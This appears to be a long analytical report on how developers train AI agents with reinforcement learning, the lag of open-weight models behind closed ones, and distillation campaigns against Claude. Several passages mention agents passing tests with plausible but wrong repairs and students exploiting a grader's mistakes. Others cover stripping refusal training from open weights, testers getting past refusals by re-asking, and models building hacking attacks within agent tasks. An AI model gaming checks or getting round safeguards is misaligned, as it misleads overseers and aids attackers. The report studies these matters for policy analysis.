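GRPO can train an agent to fix the double-charging bug much as it trains a model to answer maths questions. The training software makes eight copies of the shop's code, each in its own sandbox, and has the model attempt the repair in each. It then runs tests that the model has not seen and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. The sandboxes must be separate because one attempt's edits could otherwise break another's code and make its reward meaningless.

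Free software now handles much of this. *MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from the software company Salesforce that starts the sandboxes, runs the attempts and collects the rewards. It connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for linking models to other software. To train a new kind of agent, a user mostly has to write a short file that names the task, the tools and the scoring rule.

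The Salesforce team tested the framework on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using GRPO with eight attempts per task. Over 60 training steps, the model's success rate at fixing real software bugs rose from about 11% to about 43%. With the same code, a web-research agent improved from 22% to 52%, while an agent that used shopping, banking and other applications improved only from 48% to 55%. These results suggest that one free package can train several kinds of agent, but the success rates were measured during training, so they don't show much about how the agents would do on unfamiliar work.

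Long tasks are harder to learn from than short ones. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. It will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time, but a 300-step task only 5% of the time. If it makes eight attempts at the longer task, there is a 67% chance that all eight fail. When they do, the algorithm learns nothing, even if each attempt took hours and most of its steps were sensible.

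It is also difficult to assign credit to individual steps. Basic GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless search as much as the edit that fixed the bug when the agent succeeds, and penalizes good steps as much as the one that ruined the work when it fails.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tackles both problems by saving a copy of the computer's disk and the matching conversation after every turn. For each task, the model makes two attempts from the beginning and then three more from a saved point in each of those attempts. If both original attempts failed, the model reads the test results, chooses promising points to return to and suggests a different next move. When one of these continuations succeeds, the model also gets credit for the useful earlier work that the continuation built on.

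A team based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and compared the results with those from ordinary GRPO on the same tasks.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (difficult software repairs) | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE (long engineering tasks) | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at the command line) | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

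Ordinary GRPO made the model worse on two of the three tests, so a follower that applied the 2025 recipe to long tasks could easily waste its money. SPROUT also cut the time per training step from 3.77 hours to 2.28. Part of SPROUT's benefit comes from detailed test feedback, which is easy to get for software but scarce for many other kinds of work.

### An open recipe that starts with imitation

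Reinforcement learning cannot do much for an agent that almost never succeeds. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) applied it directly to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and the model's success rate on a sample of 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified fell from about 5% to 1%. When they first trained the model to imitate another agent's successful work, it solved 24%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 36%.

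Their project, OpenThoughts-Agent, concentrated on finding the best examples for models to imitate. The team ran more than 100 controlled experiments, changing one part of the data at a time. The source of the tasks mattered most. Training on the best of 95 sources gave a score of 32% on the SWE-bench sample, while the worst gave 0%. Longer records of work also gave better results, so the team removed any record with fewer than five turns. It produced the records with GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, whose records were better for training than those from a stronger closed model from OpenAI.

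The final dataset contains 100,000 records. Training on it raised the average score of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, from 22.8% to 44.8% across seven tests of agents. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 29.1% to 54.0%. The team released the data, the process for making it, the experimental results and the trained models, so another developer could repeat the process or download the models.

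Developing the recipe took far more computing time than following it does. Each trial on the 8-billion-parameter model took 160 chip-hours, so comparing the 95 sources of tasks took about 15,000. The team had time on public supercomputers in Germany and Italy, which many small developers could not get. Now that the results are public, other developers don't have to repeat those experiments.

### Why a published recipe may still fail

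*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training with well-known free software could look successful and then break down. A small model practised repeatedly on 160 software problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. Two standard set-ups reached a success rate of about 70%, but neither reliably kept it.

Small details caused much of the trouble. When a model made a badly formed request for a tool, the software around it often repaired the request. If the attempt then succeeded, training rewarded the bad request too, and the model made more of them. The team stopped rewarding such attempts. It also fixed differences between the calculations used to run the model and those used to train it. After all the team's corrections, the model's success rate on the practice problems reached about 96%.

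The team took corrections that already existed, found a combination that worked, and documented it. A developer that knows only the name of an algorithm may therefore be further from a working agent than it seems, though each such paper leaves the next developer with less to work out.

The team, led by researchers at the data company Snowflake, used one machine with eight high-end Nvidia B200 chips. It raised the score of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified. A 9-billion-parameter version went from 56.2% to 65.7%. In one run, each update took 11.6 minutes. At that speed, the roughly 250 updates that produced the smaller model's best score would take about two days. At an assumed price of $5 an hour per B200, they would cost about $2,000, not counting earlier failed runs.

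### From ten dollars to the frontier

Some experiments are much cheaper still. For *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in AI training jobs, using artificial problems that a program could mark. They spent $8.69 in total on one rented A100, an older Nvidia chip.

Imitating 1,200 correct answers raised the model's average score on hard problems from 0.309 to 0.828, out of a maximum of 1. Adding 60 steps of GRPO raised it only to 0.830, which could have been chance. GRPO without imitation reached 0.325. After imitation, the model tended to make the same mistake in every attempt, so answers within a group often had identical scores and GRPO had few score differences to learn from. A longer run or a larger model might have gained more. The results are encouraging for developers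 with little money who already have correct examples, but the study's problems came from a generator that supplied perfect answers for free, and most valuable work has no such generator.

*QWENGYRE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger training run, in which Alibaba trained a version of Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters to build whole software projects from written descriptions. Its success rate rose from 52.5% to 58.5% after 48 steps, which took 75 hours on 192 machines. The longest attempt at a task took four hours or more in 61% of cases. If each machine held eight chips, which is common, the run used about 20,000 times as many chip-hours as Sagtani and Garg needed to train their models.

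| Training run | Chips | Approximate chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sagtani and Garg, 3-billion-parameter model | 1 A100 | 5.5 |
| Arctic-SWE, 4-billion-parameter model | 8 B200s | 390 |
| Raoof and colleagues, reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model | 24 A100s | 1,100 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 512 H800s | 41,000 |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, 48 steps | 192 machines | 116,000, with eight chips each |
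| DeepSeek's base model for R1 | 2,048 H800s | 2,660,000 |

Only the large differences are meaningful, because the chips differ in speed and the Arctic-SWE figure is the estimate above. The R1 figure comes from TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, which gives a training time of 80 hours. A university group could afford any of the first three runs, but the last three need the resources of a company or a government. The final run produced a base model that was competitive two years ago.

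### What stays scarce

Nobody can now withdraw GRPO or the papers that extend it to agents, so other developers would still know how to train agents if the leading laboratories stopped building them. Any attempt to slow those developers down has to limit something they need that publication has not made widely available.

Strong base models are one of these. Every open recipe for agents described here starts from weights that Alibaba or OpenAI released, and much of the progress comes from those weights. Qwen3-32B, the starting point for OpenThoughts-Agent, solved 29.1% of SWE-bench Verified before its extra training. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model with an eighth as many parameters, solved 47.4% before the Arctic-SWE team trained it further. The two teams used different scaffolds and slightly different sets of problems, but the gap is large. If companies stopped releasing new weights, followers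 could keep improving the old ones, but they would eventually have to pay for pre-training themselves.

Good training environments are also scarce. Each needs a realistic task, a working sandbox and a test that accepts only correct work. Arctic-SWE checked 21,099 public software tasks and kept only 7,500. In 5,351 of the rejected tasks, an agent could pass the tests with a plausible repair that did not fix the problem, and training on such tasks can teach an agent to cheat.

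Companies are more secretive about their training tasks and data than about their algorithms. Alibaba built the tasks for its large training run internally. DeepSeek published more than 50 pages on the design and training of a later model, V4, but Raoof and colleagues found only two paragraphs about the data. Their own team ran short of varied tasks. One of its four best sources had just 997 different tasks, and making more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping before the dataset reached 100,000 records. The team made further progress by using a model to rewrite the tasks.

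AI could ease this shortage. The Arctic-SWE team used an open-weight model to find faulty tasks, and later repaired the tests for 92% of the 5,351 tasks that were too easy to pass. Software is the easiest case, though. An agent that negotiates contracts or runs a laboratory needs a test that somebody trusts, and the published methods offer little help in creating one.

Compute limits what a follower can do even with a good model and good tasks. Raoof and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on 8-billion-parameter models because they could not afford larger ones, and they do not know whether the same method would work at 32 billion. Longer tasks make the problem worse, because each attempt occupies chips for hours and the model needs many attempts for each success it can learn from. Methods like SPROUT lower the cost, but a developer with thousands of chips can use them too. Export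 controls partly determine how many chips a follower can get.

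## How far behind the closed frontier are open-weight models?

The open recipes for training agents start from weights someone else released, so how well a follower can do depends on how good those weights are. By most estimates from 2026, the best open-weight models are four to ten months behind the best closed ones. The shorter estimates probably understate the gap on long, unsupervised work.

### Measuring the lag

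The usual way to measure the gap is to find when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many test results into one score. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on 18 November. K2.6 therefore came out about five months after a closed model had passed its score.

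By the same scores, open developers took more than eight months to overtake GPT-5. This is longer than the five-month figure, which measures how long ago closed models first reached the best open model's level of ability.

Scores have margins of error, so Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up if the closed model is not significantly better. By that rule, the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. It would average six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

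Other groups have measured particular abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a wider range of skills in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares models on agent tasks such as software engineering and web research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate estimate for hacking.

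| Measurement | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Comparison of 17 tests, those with public questions | 4 to 6 |
| Comparison of 17 tests, those with private questions | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI, general ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| AISI, hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
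| Epoch AI, hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent tasks, Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |

### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on whether developers can see the test questions. Training a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI thinks open developers plausibly do this more aggressively than closed ones, so its index may understate the gap.

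CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, fit that suspicion. The model scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, against 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, so tuning to public tests may not explain the whole difference.

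Closed companies also have unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5, its counterpart for general use. If a closed model is released 114 days after training ends, and an open model matches it five months later, the open model is nearly nine months behind what the leader had internally.

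Some testing problems make open models look worse than they are. Testers often run them through outside hosting companies, whose mistakes can lower the scores, and AISI did not tune its set-up to maximise their performance. Government testers also switch off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. For a criminal who cannot get past those safeguards, an open model may be the most capable one available.

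The estimates also differ on whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's newer figure for hacking is lower than the 6 to 10 months it found for most of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues found that open developers catch up twice as fast with each new generation of abilities. Open developers took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which many experts regard as the first reliable agent. In the comparison of 17 tests, however, the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's estimate also rose, from three months to four, but this could be chance because the margin of error on the earlier figure ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

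The groups disagree partly because they count different things. Closed developers tend to take the lead with something new, and others then work out how they did it. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long the first model of each wave goes unmatched, whereas an average over all dates also includes the newer closed models released in the meantime. On Epoch AI's index, the gap closed for a while in 2024, when Meta's open Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model, and OpenAI's reasoning models then reopened it.

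### The open models that matter for agents

Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5 series and DeepSeek's V4 are the most important open models for anyone building agents in late 2026. The table compares three of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. The general index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers nine kinds of economically useful work. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. Z.ai published the ExploitBench scores, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports both sets of results.

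| Model | Parameters | Licence | General index | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 753 billion | MIT | 53 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.78 trillion | Moonshot's own | 60 | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 753 billion | Z.ai's own | 60 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not public | Closed | 61 | 77% |

The best closed model in that comparison, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 on the general index. The scores date from August, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

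Moonshot built K3 for long engineering jobs with little human oversight. 许 (2026) reports in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* that the company created more than 51 million sandboxes while training and testing it. Moonshot released the weights and the software that manages these sandboxes, but withheld the training data, the reward models and parts of the training process. K3's licence requires companies that sell access to hosted models to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Very large products must display K3's name.

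GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. The ExploitBench score therefore more than doubled over two months of releases without any new pre-training. Another developer with enough chips and good training tasks could try something similar on weights that are already public. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the model's licence follows the permissive MIT text almost word for word. Z.ai released a smaller version, with 321 billion parameters, under the MIT licence itself.

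DeepSeek V4-Pro is weaker but very cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On short hacking tasks, V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model cheaper than Opus and released seven months before V4-Pro.

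K3 has a similar weakness on long tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. Models that score within a point or two of each other on a general index can differ much more in how often they finish a long task.

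Repeated attempts can make up some of that difference. An agent with a one in ten chance of success per attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts. This works in a simulation with no defenders, but on a real network each failed attempt gives the owner a chance to notice the attack.

Everyday use, like the simulated attack, suggests that K3 trails the closed models. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the agent tests that Cloutier and colleagues selected, yet they prefer Fable for their own work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it. Moonshot AI concedes in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But K3 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Prime Intellect's test of research agents, so the ranking depends on the task.

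### What a person can run at home

A hobbyist cannot run K3 on an ordinary computer. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). The weights alone would fill more than eleven H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. In practice, running K3 would take two eight-chip machines, which would cost $48 an hour to rent at an assumed $3 per chip an hour. GLM-5.3 needs about half as much memory when stored at one byte per parameter, and would fit on one such machine.

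Few users need to rent chips themselves to use Kimi K3. 智东西's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放，海外开发者称其为“本地版Fable 5”* reports that the hosting companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks offered the model on the day Moonshot published its weights. But a hosting company can cut off a customer, so anyone who wants an agent that nobody else can stop still needs their own machines.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run at home on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Its list of findings, as of late October 2026, has no newer estimate.

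Results from agent training suggest the finding still roughly holds for software work. On SWE-bench Verified, the Arctic-SWE team's 9-billion-parameter model scored within about 8 points of Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best models in November 2025, though the two used different scaffolds. The small model's weights take up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit on a high-end gaming card. But SWE-bench Verified is a public test, and a small model trained specially for such problems is likely to be much further behind on other work.

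### Nobody can recall a released model

The owner of a closed model can cut off users or withdraw the model only because it controls access. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them to a private computer, and deleting the original page doesn't delete the copies. By 2 September 2026, less than three weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, noze had counted more than 94,000 downloads of the model and more than 441,000 of its smaller version.

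Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training is reflected in the weights they release. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further so that it stops refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with another committee of the US House of Representatives, puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing, which is a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model.

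Attackers may not need to do this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused to build an attack as part of an agent task. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, to test and strengthen safeguards. A delay gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the model, but it cannot help with flaws that nobody finds in those two weeks. Any safeguard in the weights can also still be removed.

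Open weights also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic quoted in the article replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. AISI adds that open weights let organisations keep their data private and make some kinds of safety research possible. But a developer cannot reverse a release if the harm turns out to be greater than these benefits.

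According to the House report, an attacker used a free AI security-testing tool, powered by a DeepSeek model, to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. A gap of several months behind the frontier evidently did not prevent the breaches.

### Why companies adopt open models

The Republican chairs of the two committees published the House report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation of how American companies use Chinese models. The report found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed models, and that no American open model offers the same combination.

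IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, according to the investigation, Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one model, which was part of a larger system, could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models.

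The chairs compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment. American carriers bought it because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs warn that tracing a model is even harder, because companies can adapt and rename it. They worry most about dependence on China. For the spread of agents, it matters more that ordinary businesses now have a commercial reason to host, improve and build tools for open models, because this work makes the models easier for everyone else to use. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

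### Why developers publish weights, and why they might stop

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3开放日* says the company published K3 to speed up the spread of frontier AI and help research. Free weights probably also advertise the subscriptions and hosted services that Moonshot and Z.ai sell. The House report emphasises state policy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the report says state funds and subsidised computing help leading developers bear heavy losses. The report also attributes much of these developers' progress to distillation from American models.

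These motives could weaken. Under K3's licence, large hosting companies already need a separate deal, and the House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Z.ai's delay shows that a developer can also become nervous about what its model can do. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI lists the company's 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API. Alibaba likewise kept Qwen3-Max closed while publishing other Qwen models.

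The open frontier depends on so few companies that their decisions would affect how far it lags behind the closed one. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open model from August 2025, scores about 11 points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. If Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all stopped releasing open models and nobody replaced them, the lag would grow by about a month every month for as long as closed models kept improving.

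## How does distillation carry abilities from closed models to other developers?

The owner of a closed model can keep its weights secret, but customers have to see its answers. Another developer can therefore distil the model by training its own model on those answers. According to US officials, the Chinese companies behind the best open-weight models have done this on a large scale. If so, abilities pass from closed models to open ones, and from there to anyone who downloads the weights.

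### How one model learns from another

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student to make the remaining answers more likely. Training does this by reducing a number called the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(answerᵢ | promptᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples, and p(answerᵢ | promptᵢ) is the probability that the student gives the teacher's answer to prompt i. Suppose there are two examples, and the student gives the teacher's answer a probability of 50% in one and 1% in the other. The losses are 0.69 and 4.61, which average 2.65. If training raises the 1% to 20%, the average falls to 1.15.

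Distillation corrects the student at each token, so a 1,000-token answer provides 1,000 corrections. It can also teach something about problems the student would never have solved by itself, whereas GRPO teaches nothing when every attempt fails.

Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, traces distillation to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). She notes that the big companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheap Gemini Flash models this way.

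The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that authorised distillers, such as a company distilling its own model, may also train the student on the teacher's internal probabilities or activations. For example, if the teacher gives "paid", "processed" and "complete" probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% as the next word of an answer, the company can train the student on all three numbers. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher chose, and so tends to need more examples.

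The simplest way to use a teacher model is to train the student model to copy its answers. To train an agent, the developer gives the teacher a task, such as fixing a bug that charges customers twice. The developer records every search, edit and test, then trains the student to reproduce the record.

A strong model can also grade the student's own attempts. The student tries the repair, and the strong model scores the result against a list of requirements, such as whether refunds still work. The student learns from those scores through reinforcement learning. This helps with work that no program can check, although the student may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

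Developers also ask strong models to write training tasks. A model could produce hundreds of small online shops with faulty payment code, each with tests that check whether a repair is correct. Because the tests measure success, a student model that practises on these tasks could in principle become better than the model that wrote them, which is much less likely if it only copies answers.

### Ten thousand examples from o1

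Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published an early example, *O1 Replication Journey*, about ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. They selected about 5,000 of the o1 answers they had collected, favouring ones that showed reflection and self-correction, and used GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, to translate the answers into Chinese. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter open model, on the resulting 10,750 examples in the two languages.

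| Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| General questions, first set | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| General questions, second set | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Facts, in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Facts, in Chinese (ChineseFactEval) | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Resisting false claims in a question | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Safety (WildSafety) | 92.0 | 86.5 |

All the training examples came from mathematics, yet three experts gave the trained model higher marks on 100 general questions that the team had adapted to test long-term planning. Its knowledge of facts did not improve, and its answers sometimes included invented results from searches it had not run. The model had apparently learned a way of working through problems, which is useful to an agent, but not much about the world. On one safety test of 200 questions, its failures rose from 16 to 27.

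The team also trained a mathematical version of Qwen on tens of thousands of distilled examples. It solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and o1-preview solved 12, a difference that could easily be chance. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) adds that the teacher was o1-mini, which also beat o1-preview. O1-mini solved 21 problems, well ahead of its student.

### The campaigns against Claude

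In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges for each company.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and using Claude to grade answers |
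| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Moonshot and MiniMax, which mainly wanted the skills that agents need, accounted for about 99% of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

Distillation data costs little compared with training a leading model. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, 13 million answers would cost about $780,000, not counting the prompts.

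Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, about nine times the total for all three companies in the February report. Alibaba's campaign concentrated on agentic tasks, software engineering and long pieces of work. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build training environments and internal software for developing models, so the company was getting research labour as well as examples.

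Anthropic also found that Moonshot had passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way. It kept at least some of the exchanges and used them to collect training data.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba distilled Claude's abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The Arctic-SWE team started from Qwen 3.5 and the MLExpert team from Qwen 3.6. If Anthropic is right, university researchers may have built agents partly on abilities that came from Claude, without prompting Claude themselves.

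Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, and outsiders cannot inspect most of its evidence. But other companies and US agencies have made similar accusations, and Toner told the Senate that there was strong evidence of the practice. It is less clear how much distillation matters.

### How governments have responded

In a memo to the US House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

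On 23 April the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the government promised to help American companies identify such distillation. The Next Web says the memorandum also committed the government to explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. The think tank IAPS argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the policy still needed specific accountability mechanisms and measures on access to advanced chips.

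The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in Congress described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, would go further. It would create a public list of the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions against them. A House committee approved the bill the day before the White House issued its memorandum.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). MeriTalk lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

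China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

The ministry is right that the technique is common and usually legitimate. The American complaint concerns false accounts and the use of a competitor's model in ways that violate its terms of service. A court might treat that as breach of contract or fraud, but Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that it is unsettled whether model outputs can be trade secrets. It favours sanctions, partly because American authorities would struggle to prosecute people in China.

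A Reuters investigation published in November suggests that distillation has become routine in Chinese industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Reporters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Companies have developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the training material. In one project, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several programming agents, then used those plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate the agents.

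The Chinese government encourages distillation in its documents as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Reuters found no document in which it told companies to distil American models.

### Have the defences worked?

Anthropic looks for unusual patterns of use, shares information with other laboratories, checks some types of accounts more carefully, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. It also withholds Claude's raw reasoning from customers. Toner warns that many such measures will also affect legitimate customers, so a company that tightens them too far loses business.

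Early attempts to stop distillation had poor results. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group. The rise from 16 million exchanges to 151 million might partly reflect better detection, but it does not suggest that the February disclosures deterred anyone.

Reducing the number of exchanges may also hinder distillation less than it seems. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of Alibaba's requests, about 1.5 million would still have got through, some 140 times the number of examples in the Shanghai experiment. A company trying to match a 2026 model probably needs far more examples than that experiment used, but Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Making each answer less informative, for example by hiding the reasoning behind it, could therefore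 be more effective than limiting the number of answers.

By late November, defences against distillation appeared to be having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible.

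Z.ai had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, only about a month late. New American restrictions on overseas computing could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, but the defences did not cause that further delay. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that the company says matches models three or four times its size. The evidence that the defences contributed to the delay at all comes from one anonymous source, so it is suggestive at best.

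Safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work, according to a person familiar with the company cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot then began distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases were attractive substitutes for models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A distiller needs only one good teacher model, so how well the defences work depends largely on the least protected strong model. If Anthropic's best model were completely secure but a rival's model three months behind it were not, followers would lose access to about three months of progress. Even if every American company protected its models perfectly, followers could distil open-weight models, as the OpenThoughts-Agent team did with GLM-4.7.

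### How much of the progress does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended the practice as standard. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

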